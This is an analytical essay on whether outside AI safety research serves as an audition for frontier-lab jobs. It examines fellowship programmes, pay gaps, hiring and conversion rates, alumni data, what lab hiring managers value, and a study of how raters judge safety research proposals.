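# Outside AI safety research as an audition for frontier-lab employment

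## What does it mean to call outside safety research an audition?

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, including systems more capable than any that exist today. Much of it consists of experiments that test whether an existing model could help someone build a weapon, whether it deceives its users, or whether researchers can predict its next actions from its internal computations. Some of it is mathematics or philosophy about machines not yet built. Work on making systems act as people intend is called alignment.

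A large share of this work happens inside frontier labs, the commercial companies that train the most capable AI models, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Outside research is AI safety research by people who don't work for a frontier lab: academics and their students, nonprofit staff, grant-funded independent researchers, and fellows. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a late-2025 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, traces the field from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded 25 years earlier, through a few academics at Oxford and Berkeley. It describes a present in which AI companies and well-funded nonprofits do more and more of the work and universities struggle to keep up. The nonprofits include Redwood Research, Apollo Research and METR, which tests frontier models for dangerous abilities.

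Many newcomers enter through a fellowship, a funded and mentored research placement of a few months. For example, MATS, a nonprofit programme based mainly in Berkeley and London, offers its January 2027 cohort twelve weeks of mentored research, $6,400 a month, housing, meals, and up to $16,000 a month of computing power for technical projects. The mentors come from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as from outside groups such as Redwood, and fellows can apply to stay for another six to twelve months. There are many similar programmes, and cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) helps career-changers keep track of the deadlines. Some are run by labs, including Anthropic's four-month fellowship, which pays $3,850 a week according to Rumage's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* (2026). Some of its fellows go on to full-time jobs at the company.

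### Why outsiders look toward the labs

Pay is the easiest attraction to quantify. In early 2026, Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, a job posting for its alignment team, offered a salary of $350,000 to $500,000, plus equity. A MATS stipend would come to $76,800 over a full year. The salary alone is about four and a half to six and a half times the stipend, though MATS also provides free housing and food, which narrows the gap somewhat.

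Not every outside job pays far less than a lab. METR's August 2026 listing for *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* gives a range of $286,000 to $503,000. METR tells applicants that its base salaries are competitive with those of top labs, though as a nonprofit it has no shares to offer. The large pay gap is between lab employees and people still in training. Transformer puts the average computer science PhD stipend at roughly a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI. Students and fellows also have the shortest track records, so a single project makes up more of the work an employer can judge them by.

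Labs also have more computing power than outsiders can rent, and their staff work with unreleased models. *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (Chandar and Frazier, 2026) describes OpenAI's researchers as months ahead of the public frontier. A lab-run fellowship doesn't necessarily close that gap. Anthropic told applicants for its 2026 cohorts that they would mostly use open-source models and public interfaces. Lab employees' advantage is probably smaller than its reputation, though. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that many researchers feel their work is less relevant without model access, but the same article notes that some lab employees say they have little more access than academics do.

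Many people also conclude that the work matters most at a lab. Bilal Chughtai's *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* (2025), written as he was about to join a frontier lab's safety team, gives the usual argument that safety research helps only if it changes an important system that people deploy. Outsiders have to get their ideas to the people who build that system, persuade them, and then compete with their other priorities, whereas insiders have managers whose job includes making the case for their ideas. If very powerful AI is only a few years off, outside ideas have less time to reach the labs. *Should you work at a frontier AI company* adds that a lab's researchers may be able to study systems far more advanced than any available elsewhere. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith left the grantmaker Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025 for similar reasons. In *Leaving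 Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he wrote that working there might be the best way he could help, but that he wasn't confident of it.

A commenter on Chughtai's post wrote that the main reason to work at a lab is that it offers more money and status than working elsewhere. The commenter also asked why so many people outside the labs do the same kinds of safety work that the labs already do. These people give up the salary and access to unreleased models, yet still work on crowded problems. The commenter mentioned in passing that such people might get hired later.

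### The claim and its parts

The audition claim, a serious version of that passing remark, is that the prospect of a lab job changes what some outsiders study, how they study it, or what they say. Any such change is an audition effect. The claim rests on comparing a researcher as she is with the same researcher without that prospect, which nobody can observe directly. She can show the effect without being cynical or even aware of it. A researcher who badly wants the job but would have done exactly the same work without that prospect shows no audition effect.

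An audition effect on problem choice would mean that people leave theoretical questions for the problems a lab works on because they want a job there. Anthropic's job posting lists its alignment team's research topics, including scalable oversight (keeping a model honest once it is more capable than the people checking it), AI control (keeping a model safe in unfamiliar or adversarial conditions) and "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so they can study the failure. Anyone hoping to join can choose a problem from that list. Chughtai points out that labs mostly do the research that needs their models and computers, and that highly theoretical work tends to happen elsewhere, if it happens at all.

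A researcher can adapt her methods and working style to suit an employer without changing the problem she studies. If she studies deception in AI systems, she could try to prove a theorem about it, or she could run an experiment on a current language model and have a graph in six weeks. She could work alone for a year or join a fast project with five co-authors. According to the posting, the employer wants experience with empirical projects and prefers people who like fast-moving collaboration over long solo efforts, so an applicant has some idea which of these choices would help her application.

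The remaining part is willingness to criticise. Outsiders can argue in public that a lab's past decision to release a model was dangerous, which is awkward for employees to do. Carlsmith lists the effect on people's willingness to speak out against Anthropic among the costs of so much safety talent gathering there. This also matters for policy. Irwin (2026) reports in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* that lawmakers increasingly support outside bodies that would audit the labs, but that too few people have the skills. With so few candidates, the people auditors want to hire are likely to overlap with those applying to labs. An audition effect on criticism is also the hardest of the three to detect, because there is no record of the papers people chose not to write.

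Evidence for one part of the claim does little to support the others. For example, a researcher can pick her topic from a lab's list and still publish work showing that the lab's safeguards fail.

### Four other explanations

Even if outside work closely resembles lab work, outside researchers may not be auditioning for lab jobs. Sometimes the labs will have copied the outside work. Chughtai observes that most promising safety agendas began outside the labs, and that Redwood pioneered AI control before labs took it up. Even where labs do influence outside work, the hope of a job is only one way that could happen.

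One alternative is a selection effect, in which the people who get in already share a lab's interests. MATS screens applicants to its empirical track with standard tests of research taste and coding. Mentors then rank applicants, applicants rank projects, and a matching process combines the rankings. These steps could produce a cohort with lab-like interests without anyone changing their mind. Following the same people over time would help distinguish selection from an audition effect. If selection explains the resemblance, a researcher's topics should stay much the same once a lab job becomes a realistic possibility for her, rather than shift.

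Dependence on funders is harder to separate from the labs' influence. Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving, the new name of Open Philanthropy and the publication's own main funder, has put more than $205 million since January 2024 into groups working on the transition to advanced AI. Someone who needs the next grant will care about that funder's preferences whether or not she wants to work at Anthropic. The two influences are easiest to distinguish when funders and labs disagree. If grantmakers lose interest in a topic for which labs still hire, one could check whether researchers stay with it. One could also compare grantees who would take a lab job with similarly funded grantees who have ruled it out.

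In practice the two influences often occur together. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, blamed the sentiments of Anthropic's leadership "and associated grantmakers" for a surge of work on mechanistic interpretability (reverse-engineering the inner workings of models). Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, counts frontier-lab employees and the OpenAI Foundation among the sources of safety funding and suspects that other large donors' fortunes also depend heavily on AI. Lab wealth could therefore steer outside research through grants alone. That would be a form of lab influence, and worrying for some purposes, but it wouldn't be an audition effect.

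Deference to mentors is even closer to auditioning. Fellows typically work out their project with their mentor in the early weeks, according to *Applying to MATS*, and a beginner has good reason to trust someone who knows the field. Deference alone should lead fellows under the same mentor to similar projects regardless of where they hope to work, so it can't fully explain projects that differ according to career plans. But deference and auditioning are hard to separate when the mentor works at a lab, because the mentor may also be the fellow's best referee there, and the same advice can both teach the fellow and hint at what the employer likes.

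The remaining possibility is that outsiders sincerely agree with the labs about which problems are important, as the argument about short routes to impact would predict. One way to test this is to look at researchers who aren't seeking a lab job: those who have turned down an offer, professors who don't intend to leave, and people who object to working at labs on principle. If they choose the same problems as often as researchers who hope to be hired, agreement is enough to explain the pattern. A hiring freeze would also be a good test, because it changes the job prospects without changing the arguments for working on a problem. A lab's decision to abandon a topic would be a worse test. When Google DeepMind pulled back from some of its interpretability work in late 2025, an outsider who did the same might have been following the jobs, or might have concluded that a capable team had learned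 something.

Asking researchers why they chose their problem won't settle whether the choice was an audition effect. Chughtai worries that money can shape the worldview of people who already work at a lab, and the hope of money could plausibly do the same to those who don't yet. A researcher might then truthfully say she considers control research the most important problem in the field, even though she would not have come to believe this without the prospect of a lab job. By the definition above, this still counts as an audition effect.

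### One fellow, four months

In an invented example, Ruta, who has a mathematics degree and two years' experience as a software engineer, applies to a nonprofit's four-month fellowship. She proposes a theoretical question: what would make a system that can rewrite its own code keep its original goals? A mentor who works at a frontier lab picks her, mostly because she codes well and her application mentioned monitoring. The mentor has already selected for coding skill, since another applicant with the same question but weaker Python was not picked.

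In the first month she and her mentor settle on a project. He thinks her question will take years and proposes a smaller one, whether a cheap model can detect flaws that a stronger model has deliberately put in its code. She agrees, partly out of deference, since he knows more than she does. She also finds his case convincing, because labs will soon rely on monitors like this one. The foundation funding the fellowship wants to see papers by the end of it, and she knows that her mentor's team is hiring. All of these reasons favor the smaller project, and an outsider can't tell how much each one contributed to her decision. She may not be able to tell either.

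In the second month, she chooses a method. She could test one openly available model and have a clear curve of detection rates within three weeks, or she could vary how the saboteur was trained, which would take the rest of the fellowship and might produce messy results. She chooses the first option, and the four-month deadline would be enough to explain that choice. But she then spends nine days turning her working scripts into a polished public code base, which neither her mentor nor her funder asked for, because she pictures an interviewer opening the files. Of everything in the project, this is the closest to a pure audition effect, though it is also useful to other people, who can now reuse her code.

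By the third month, she has found that her monitor misses a type of sabotage that her mentor's lab has publicly said its own monitoring catches. Her draft names the lab in the abstract. The mentor objects, fairly, that she tested an open model and not the lab's system, and she moves the comparison to an appendix. She could have made that edit out of ordinary caution, deference, or reluctance to annoy a future employer. It would help to know what she would have done if the claim had come from a company that didn't employ her mentor and that she never wanted to join.

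In the last month she gives a talk, submits the paper and applies for the job. The question about self-modifying systems is still in her notes. The lab might turn her down, and she might decide not to try again. If she then goes back to the old question, with the same funder and mentor, the hope of a job probably had a lot to do with her choice to work on monitors. If she carries on with monitors, perhaps she believed in them all along, or perhaps she has become good at them, and a project she would not have chosen without the hope of a job is now the one she knows how to do.

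## How many outside researchers want lab jobs, and how many get them?

Ruta's chances in that last application would depend heavily on which fellowship she had done. Anthropic hires more than a third of the people who complete its own programme. MATS is closer to Ruta's nonprofit fellowship. Its published totals combine the labs with many other employers, but a follow-up of one of its 2024 groups suggests much worse odds of getting a lab job. The most direct evidence of how many people want these jobs comes from a few dozen MATS fellows in 2024.

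### Anthropic's three figures

Anthropic launched its fellowship as a pilot for 10 to 15 people, who would work with a company mentor for six months from March 2025. It later reported that over 40% of this first cohort had joined Anthropic full-time. If the cohort was the planned size, that could mean as few as five to seven people, and one person's decision would have changed the conversion rate by seven to ten percentage points.

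The programme then grew quickly, and its term was cut from six months to four. Anthropic now counts more than 200 fellows since early 2025 and says that over 35% of fellows from past cohorts joined full-time to work on AI safety. That would be at least 70 people if all 200 had finished, but the true number may well be lower because the 200 probably include fellows who were still in the programme. In an advert posted in May, Anthropic (2026) put the share of fellows in previous cohorts who received a full-time offer at 25–50%.

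All three can be true. The first two count people who joined, while the advert counts offers, and some people turn offers down. The advert also gives a range, presumably running from the worst cohort to the best, whereas "over 35%" pools everyone. Large recent cohorts dominate a pooled rate, so it can fall well below the first cohort's rate. These invented numbers fit everything Anthropic has reported:

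| Invented cohort | Fellows | Received an offer | Joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 6 (50%) | 5 (42%) |
| Second | 40 | 13 (33%) | 12 (30%) |
| Third | 60 | 25 (42%) | 23 (38%) |
| All | 112 | 44 (39%) | 40 (36%) |

Some fellows join Anthropic months after they finish, so the hiring rate for a cohort that has just ended will be higher in a year. Publication rates show a similar drop, from over 80% of fellows in one early cohort to over 65% of all fellows so far. The fall in the hiring rate from 40% to 35% is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic has become harder to get into.

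These rates should not be applied to outside researchers in general. Anthropic's fellows have already passed a reference check, technical assessments, interviews and a research discussion. The advert also lists interest in a full-time role at Anthropic among the signs of a good fit, as an earlier version did in similar wording. This gives people who don't want a lab job a reason not to apply.

For those who get in, the fellowship is close to a literal audition. Anthropic doesn't guarantee anyone an offer, but it tells applicants that strong performance may show they would suit a permanent job. The programme also seems to be one of the main routes to a job there. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, says in its summary of Anthropic's advert for someone to run the fellowship that the programme has contributed to a majority of the company's recent alignment papers and new hires. That claim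 is second-hand, and "contributed" is vague, but an outsider who wants to join the alignment team could reasonably decide to apply to the fellowship first.

### OpenAI's fellowship

OpenAI (2026) announced a similar pilot, the OpenAI Safety Fellowship, on 6 April. It runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. Fellows get a monthly stipend, computing support, an OpenAI mentor and credits for using OpenAI's models, but no access to its internal systems. OpenAI expects each to produce something substantial, such as a paper, a benchmark or a dataset. They can work remotely or in Berkeley at Constellation, a research centre that also hosts Anthropic's fellows and handles Anthropic's applications.

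OpenAI asked applicants for reference contacts, as an employer would, and described the programme as a way to develop the next generation of talent. Its announcement doesn't mention job offers. The first cohort finishes in February, so it will be some time before anyone can calculate what share of participants get lab jobs.

OpenAI announced its safety fellowship hours after a New Yorker investigation reported that the company had dissolved two of its safety teams, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026). Anyone who spends five months working toward a job on a lab's safety team risks the team being dissolved before they can join it.

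### What MATS fellows wanted in 2024

During its winter 2023-24 programme, MATS asked its fellows which organisations they would like to see at a careers fair. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were the most requested. This is fairly direct evidence that outside researchers are interested in lab jobs, though a fellow could want to meet Anthropic out of curiosity, and the question can't identify those who would rather start their own organisation.

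In an online discussion of the ranking, one reader suspected that the labs weren't the most useful places for most of these fellows to work, and asked what the ranking implied about the programme's culture. MATS replied that most of the cohort were working on topics for which the labs had world-leading teams. The reader answered that people probably wanted lab jobs because they liked the labs' research, but also chose that research because they wanted lab jobs. A single survey can't separate these two effects. A Google DeepMind employee gave more practical reasons for preferring a lab, saying that beginners could learn more engineering there and that Redwood, an obvious alternative for anyone working on AI control, didn't seem to be hiring.

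MATS also had mentors rate how strongly each fellow was motivated by reducing the risks from AI. They gave 85% of fellows at least 6 out of 10. Of those who scored 5 or lower, 63% had a mentor at a lab, compared with 27% of the rest. Lab mentors may attract more careerists, or they may rate more strictly, and MATS thought both explanations were probably right. But if the ratings covered the same 56 fellows whose prospects the mentors assessed, the low-scoring group was only about eight people, five of them with lab mentors.

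According to the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, mentors thought that 41% of the 56 fellows, or about 23 people, could get a job offer from a lab's safety team. They thought 77% could write a first-author paper for a top conference and 16% could found a new safety organisation. These were guesses about ability, and a capable fellow may still not get an offer if no lab has an opening.

Thirty-six MATS fellows stayed on for a four-month extension from April to July 2024. Near the end, MATS surveyed 16 of them about their plans, and about five months later it followed up with 18. Most had aimed for a frontier lab, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to join one and succeeded. One person had joined a lab in a technical role outside safety. Of the 18, about six were doing independent research, four were pursuing PhDs and three had no job.

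This shows that in 2024 a mentor's belief that someone could get an offer was far from a guarantee of one. Labs may still have hired some of the cohort, since the 18 were only half of the extension group, and anyone who had gone straight from the main programme to a lab would have had little reason to sign up for the extension. The fellows seem to have known that an offer was far from certain. At least 60% of those surveyed worried whether they were technically ready, and they mentioned the three to five years of engineering experience that top labs asked for. Some wondered whether to wait for particular lab openings.

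The 2024 results are a poor guide to anyone's odds today. In January 2026, MATS's co-executive director, Ryan Kidd, told The Cognitive Revolution (*Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*) that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling every year. At that rate, at least two-thirds of the team would have joined within the past year.

Even so, Kidd said many people retrain and then can't get hired. Hiring managers told MATS that they had the money and a clear need to hire, but too few applicants met their standard. Part of the problem is that every new hire takes up a manager's time. Kidd believed one manager on Anthropic's team had 18 people reporting to them. Fast-growing teams therefore want recruits who can soon lead others, which is difficult for someone who has just finished a twelve-week fellowship.

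### Where MATS alumni work now

MATS's recent totals don't separate the labs from other employers. In *Apply to MATS 9.0*, its 2025 call for applications, MATS reported that 80% of the alumni who had finished before 2025 were working on AI safety or security. It reported that more than 200 of them worked at organisations including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, the think tank RAND, Redwood, METR and Apollo.

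*Apply to MATS Summer 2026* reports 446 fellows over four years. About 80% of alumni work directly in AI safety or security, and around 10%, or roughly 45 people, have co-founded AI safety start-ups.

An older survey also doesn't show how many people went to labs. In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 of them (46%) responded. Of the 72, 49% were working or interning on alignment or control, 29% were doing alignment research independently, and 1.4% were working on capabilities, meaning making AI systems more powerful. MATS told a reader who asked about lab jobs that people on lab safety teams had generally chosen the first category, which also included everyone doing alignment or control work elsewhere.

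That survey probably also made the programme look better than it was. Even without the independent researchers, it implies that about 35 alumni work on safety for every one who works on capabilities. MATS has since tracked its alumni's careers and given a ratio of 8 to 1. Some of the difference could reflect real changes, but alumni who have left safety work also have less reason to fill in a survey about it.

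MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 responses, mostly from recent cohorts. According to its analysis, the respondents are heavily skewed toward the engaged and successful. The analysis also has a "frontier lab" column, with figures from 50% to 100% depending on the cohort. These figures are almost certainly much higher than the share of MATS fellows the labs hire, probably because the column includes other employers by mistake. In eight of the nine cohorts listed, at least 90% of respondents also count as working at an AI safety organisation, and in the newest cohort the "frontier lab" figure is 100% of 18 people.

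### What 647 LinkedIn profiles can show

One analyst compiled a broader dataset from the LinkedIn profiles of 647 people who had done at least one of nine fellowships. MATS is the largest, with 218 people, followed by GovAI with 118 and ERA with 84, both of which have many governance researchers. About 80% of the alumni were still working in AI safety, most of them in the nonprofit sector. If that is right, most fellows who stay in the field don't end up at a lab. The analyst described both results as rough, having used AI tools to extract the data and judged by eye who counted as working in AI safety.

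The dataset doesn't give the share of alumni who went on to work at labs. When a reader asked for this figure, the analyst estimated 4.5%, or around 30 people, but excluded anyone explicitly on a lab's safety team. Those people must be counted to measure how often outside safety researchers get the jobs they want. Even a corrected figure would be hard to interpret, because the nine fellowships include several aimed at policy work and one for journalists, and most fellows in those programs presumably never hoped to join an alignment team.

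The sample is also limited to people who mention the fellowship on LinkedIn, perhaps a third to a half of all alumni. Another reader compared the sample's 218 MATS profiles with the 446 alumni that MATS reports, and suspected that people who had left the field were more likely to be missing.

The data are more useful for measuring how many people do more than one fellowship. Of the 647 people, 72 (11.1%) did another fellowship afterwards. The rate was 20.2% for ERA but 6.9% for MATS, one of the most prestigious of the nine fellowships. Some of these people needed longer to change careers, and others may have needed the stipend. For anyone hoping to join a lab, a second fellowship also means several more months of producing work with a future employer in mind.

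### How much of the field already works at Anthropic

The share of the field that the labs already employ is another measure of their pull. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, has supplied many of the field's researchers and funders. In an online argument about the movement and Anthropic, one participant wrote that more than half of the movement's "talent-weighted" safety people were Anthropic employees. When challenged, the participant put the figure at about 55% and said it came from spreadsheets made over several years and discussed with other people. The challenger especially doubted the figure if it included non-technical staff.

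"Talent-weighted" means that some people count for more than others. If Anthropic employed 100 of 250 safety researchers, its share by headcount would be 40%, but someone who thought each of them was worth 1.8 of the others would report 55%. The participant's simple count of full-time staff put Anthropic's share well above 50%, and the participant thought this overcounted Anthropic. Whether weighting raises or lowers the share, the result depends on one person's opinion of several hundred colleagues.

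People disagree about who belongs in the count. In a similar dispute about METR, a small organisation, one person named 14 people on its staff list who had long been part of the AI safety community. A METR employee thought that only two or three of the current staff had held full-time technical safety jobs before joining. Because the definitions are so loose, the 55% figure is best treated as one close observer's impression that Anthropic employs a very large share of the movement's safety researchers.

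Even a precise figure wouldn't measure a newcomer's chances, because many of Anthropic's senior safety researchers came from OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Their moves raised Anthropic's share without any outsider getting a job.

### The people who try

There are few lab safety jobs compared with the number of people who want to enter the field. One press count from 2026 found about 373 full-time safety staff at four labs, or 3.4% of the labs' employees. That year, MATS received about 2,200 applications for its summer programme and made about 120 offers, roughly one for every 18 applicants. About 600 applicants reached the final stage, in which mentors rank them, and some 480 of those received no offer. In an earlier period, when MATS accepted about 15% of applicants, Kidd wrote that many of those it rejected were very proficient researchers or engineers who couldn't find better options.

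Nobody knows how many of the 2,200 wanted to work at a lab. If half did, and labs eventually hire 40 of the 120 people who received offers, then 1,100 people wanted a lab job and 40 will get one, or about 27 for each hire. That hiring rate is close to the one Anthropic reports for its own fellows, and is probably too high for MATS. Both inputs are guesses, and some of the people MATS rejected will reach a lab by another route. But even if the true ratio were a third of this estimate, there would still be nine people who wanted a lab job for each hire.

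The audition claim applies to everyone who hopes for a lab job, because people choose and shape their projects before they find out whether they will be hired. If Ruta chose to work on monitors in the hope of a job and the lab turns her down, the field has still lost four months of her theoretical work and gained a monitoring experiment. A conversion rate counts her only as someone the lab didn't hire, and it leaves out anyone who made the same choice but never got into a fellowship.

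A lab that hires 40 people a year could therefore influence the work of several hundred more, depending on how people respond to long odds. Someone who puts her chances at one in 27 may decide she might as well work on what she likes, or she may study the last few hires and try to do what they did.

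## What do labs look for when they hire safety researchers?

In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders at labs, nonprofits, think tanks and government bodies. The strongest hiring signal they described was having worked with the candidate directly, or having a trusted colleague who had and would vouch for her. MATS reports that this is far richer evidence than credentials, interviews or even publications. An outsider who studied a lab's last few hires could read their papers and code, but not the private recommendations that probably counted for more.

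Labs value references because managers are short of time, as Kidd described, and teams therefore look for people who need little supervision and can contribute at once. A paper doesn't show how much help its author needed, but someone who worked beside the author for three months knows. The employer also has to know how much the referee's praise is worth, which is often hard to judge in academic references. MATS quotes the complaint that "every professor says their students are brilliant".

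MATS has an interest in this conclusion, since its main work is connecting junior researchers with well-known mentors. It also describes the report as a synthesis of impressions and doesn't separate the labs' answers from everyone else's. But the labs' procedures fit the finding. Anthropic lists a reference check for its fellowship alongside the initial application, before the technical assessments and interviews, and OpenAI also requires referees.

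If references matter this much, an outsider who wants a lab job mostly has to impress a few people whose judgment the lab trusts. Some of these people, such as the Redwood staff who mentor at MATS, don't work at a lab.

### Fellowships, papers, code and tests

Newcomers usually earn a reference through a fellowship project, where a mentor can see how they choose, run and explain experiments, and how they manage on their own. But employers told MATS that three months is often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision.

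Papers matter less for getting in than many applicants might expect. Anthropic tells prospective fellows that they don't need a PhD, prior machine-learning experience or publications, and that it cares much more about their ability to execute research than about their credentials. OpenAI also puts research ability, technical judgment and execution first. A paper still helps, because referees can praise specific work and applicants can discuss it in Anthropic's research discussion.

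Public code also counts, and Anthropic lists a record of open-source contributions as a strength in its advert. The employers MATS interviewed specifically wanted people who can find their way around a large production code base and coordinate with other teams. Ruta's nine days of polishing wouldn't show much of these skills, because she wrote all the code herself. A few accepted changes to a tool that other people maintain would probably show more.

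Tests of coding skill probably affect research least. An applicant can practise Python in the evenings without changing her research question.

Outside safety research is an audition mainly for research roles. MATS distinguishes these roles, which explore new safety ideas, from implementation roles, which build those ideas into products without making the model worse at coding or following instructions. Outsiders have little chance at implementation roles whatever they do, because labs fill them largely from their existing engineers and nobody can study that work from outside.

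### Iterators and Connectors

In MATS's terms, "Iterators" quickly run experiments on an established research agenda, "Connectors" create new agendas, and "Amplifiers" manage projects and help other researchers get more done. In its 2024 report, MATS ranked Iterators as the greatest need of lab safety teams, followed by Amplifiers. It listed Connectors only under independent research, where they ranked below Iterators. The late-2025 interviews still showed a strong preference for Iterators in technical research.

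This makes sense if most organisations have one Connector, who founded them, and a staff who iterate on the founder's agenda, as the later report's author wrote in a comment. Ruta's question about self-modifying systems was a Connector's question, but her mentor gave her an Iterator's project.

Most of the technical organisations in the later interviews expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over more of the routine experiments. The author added that labs still want Iterators but admit that AI will largely replace Iterators' skills within a few years, so they increasingly want people who can do both jobs, or Iterators with extremely good research taste. Research taste is the ability to pick promising questions and scope them sensibly without constant guidance.

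If this is right, copying a lab's current agenda is poor preparation for a job there in 2028, and the prospect of being hired might encourage outsiders to start new lines of work. But these are predictions from people who are mostly hiring Iterators today. When a reader asked how well the 2024 report had held up, the author replied that MATS hadn't formally checked. It is also hard to audition as a Connector, because a new agenda can take years to show results and few people can vouch for it. So someone applying this winter would be sensible to show that she can iterate.

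### What the labs publish

Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* is the closest thing to a lab's list of the research it wants. Other researchers often ask Anthropic's alignment team what they can work on now that AI developers will find useful later, and team members wrote up problems they considered important in response. These include measuring how capable and how well aligned models are, working out what a model is "thinking", monitoring models for sabotage, supervising models that are smarter than their supervisors, and resisting jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). Almost all of this work calls for experiments on language models.

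Anthropic calls the list a "tasting menu" and says it is incomplete and doesn't describe the team's own work. Many of the items are there because the team would like to see progress on them but can't spare the people. For instance, the team knows of no existing work on automatically finding inputs that a strong model understands and a weak one doesn't. An outsider who took up that problem would be working on something neglected. It could still be a worse audition than a crowded topic, since fewer people at the company would be doing anything similar and able to judge the results.

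Fellows have less freedom, because their projects must be empirical, fit Anthropic's research priorities and aim at a public output such as a paper. Anthropic's mentors pitch ideas, and fellows choose one and shape it. The ideas extend beyond commercially useful topics to include model welfare, the study of whether AI systems have interests that matter morally.

OpenAI lists its fellowship's priorities as safety evaluation, ethics, robustness, scalable mitigations, privacy-preserving methods, oversight of AI agents and severe misuse. It especially wants work that is "empirically grounded", though it also welcomes applicants from social science and human-computer interaction. The two companies' lists overlap most on evaluation, robustness and oversight, so someone who would be happy at either company has a reason to work on one of those three rather than ethics or model welfare.

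Google DeepMind's notices describe the people it wants in more detail. Farquhar and Shah (2026) wrote in *We're hiring! (July 2026)* that their safety team wasn't looking for any one type of person and that hires could lean towards engineering or science. Google DeepMind's advert from the same month, *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026), requires three years of experience in software development, machine-learning engineering or machine-learning research. It lists experience working on the safety of frontier systems and training large models as preferred.

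An earlier Google DeepMind notice, for its applied interpretability team, was narrower. The company expected the new hire to stick to using models' internal workings in production, and thought the job would suit someone who broadly agreed with the team's leaders. It said the leaders would choose projects for their effect on safety, not for commercial reasons. An applicant would need to share, or at least appear to share, the leaders' views about what matters.

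The labs' forecasts also differ somewhat from MATS's. In an interview with Rohin Shah, who leads Google DeepMind's safety team, Wiblin reports that demand for software engineering is growing relative to demand for machine-learning research, though conceptual ability and taste are still important. Someone deciding how to spend the next two years could reasonably conclude from this that she should become a better engineer, and from the MATS interviews that she should develop her own research agenda.

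### The project that fits

The labs' stated preferences favour experimental projects on problems with language models that a lab already recognises. These projects produce a result within a few months, since Anthropic wants fellows who "can implement ideas quickly", and end in a public paper, benchmark or dataset. Anthropic also says in its advert that it works as one team on a few large research efforts rather than on smaller, more specific puzzles, and so greatly values communication skills.

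The rest of the profile is inference. These documents describe fellowships and particular jobs. No lab says that a theorem would count against an applicant, but a theorist has fewer ways to show what the adverts ask for. A clean graph of one effect probably also helps an applicant more than a careful account of five conflicting effects, because a busy reader can understand the graph quickly and describe it to a colleague.

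*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a study of whether AI models can judge safety research proposals, gives more detail about what mentors like. Baig and colleagues started with 93 proposals that researchers at Anthropic, Redwood and the UK's AI Security Institute had pitched to Anthropic's fellows, and used a model to generate new ones. They told the model to propose testing when a method fails rather than whether it works, to address the hardest step openly, and to avoid studying failure modes that don't exist. They also told it that a sceptic should be able to say what she would do differently after seeing the result.

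This is mostly good advice, and Ruta's monitoring project easily follows it. But it would count against her original question, because she would struggle to show that the failure she worries about already happens.

The instructions also required ideas to be useful to Anthropic and excluded most mechanistic interpretability. Anthropic's fellowship does support interpretability, so these restrictions were specific to this dataset and aren't a guide to company policy. The researchers scored each new proposal by its similarity to the staff-written ones. They found that selecting for similarity made the proposals better, in their own judgment, but less novel compared with the staff's work. A fellow who models her proposal on previous winners may well end up with a better but less novel proposal too.

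She may also misjudge what experienced researchers like. When Baig and colleagues had models score which proposal in each pair was more novel, the scores correlated with human raters' preferences at between 0.36 and 0.51. Raters also tended to favour the project that looked harder to finish, so proposing a safe project isn't obviously the way to impress them. But every proposal in the study was for a short empirical project, so the results are only weak evidence that raters would welcome a different kind of research.

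### How much do experienced judges agree?

Baig and colleagues collected those preferences from ten safety researchers at MATS and Constellation, who had between six months and four years of experience. They asked the researchers to score proposals from 1 to 5 as if they were mentors choosing projects for Anthropic's fellowship, and to give a 5 to an idea that would make a good post on Anthropic's alignment blog. Each researcher had about 18 minutes to score a set of three short proposals.

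At first, two raters preferred the same proposal only 53% of the time, barely above chance. The raters then discussed their scores in pairs and revised them. After that, when a rater reported strong confidence, her preference matched those of people outside her discussion 68% of the time. The final benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals that a confident rater scored at least two points apart. The researchers estimate human agreement on those pairs at 77%.

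That 77% therefore describes the clear cases. It may be slightly too low for those cases, because the estimate often combines scores from two people who use the scale differently. Baig and colleagues got 83% when they used only scores from raters who had scored both proposals, which was possible for 50 of the 92 pairs.

Two judges can also agree and both be wrong. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and each judge independently picks it with probability *p*. The judges then agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)², so 77% agreement implies each judge is right about 87% of the time, and 53% agreement implies about 62%. At 62%, a majority vote of three judges would still pick the worse proposal almost one time in three. If the judges share a bias, they could agree this often and be less accurate.

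Raters sometimes disagree for reasons that have little to do with the research. Baig and colleagues used a model to sort 129 disagreements by cause. In 23%, the raters had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise, and in 21% they weighed importance, tractability and novelty differently. In another 17%, one rater had misread the proposal, and in 6% both found it confusing. Clearer writing could therefore win over some raters even if the idea is no better.

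Hiring managers see much more of a candidate than a 250-word proposal, so they should do better than these raters. But the study helps explain why they prefer to ask someone who has watched the candidate work for months.

### When AI can write the paper

AI may make written work an even weaker signal. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues entered two AI-written proposals, chosen from a batch of 40, in the first round of project selection for Anthropic's fellowship without telling the selectors. Nobody noticed that AI had written them. One came last, but the other ranked 37th out of 74 against proposals from full-time researchers.

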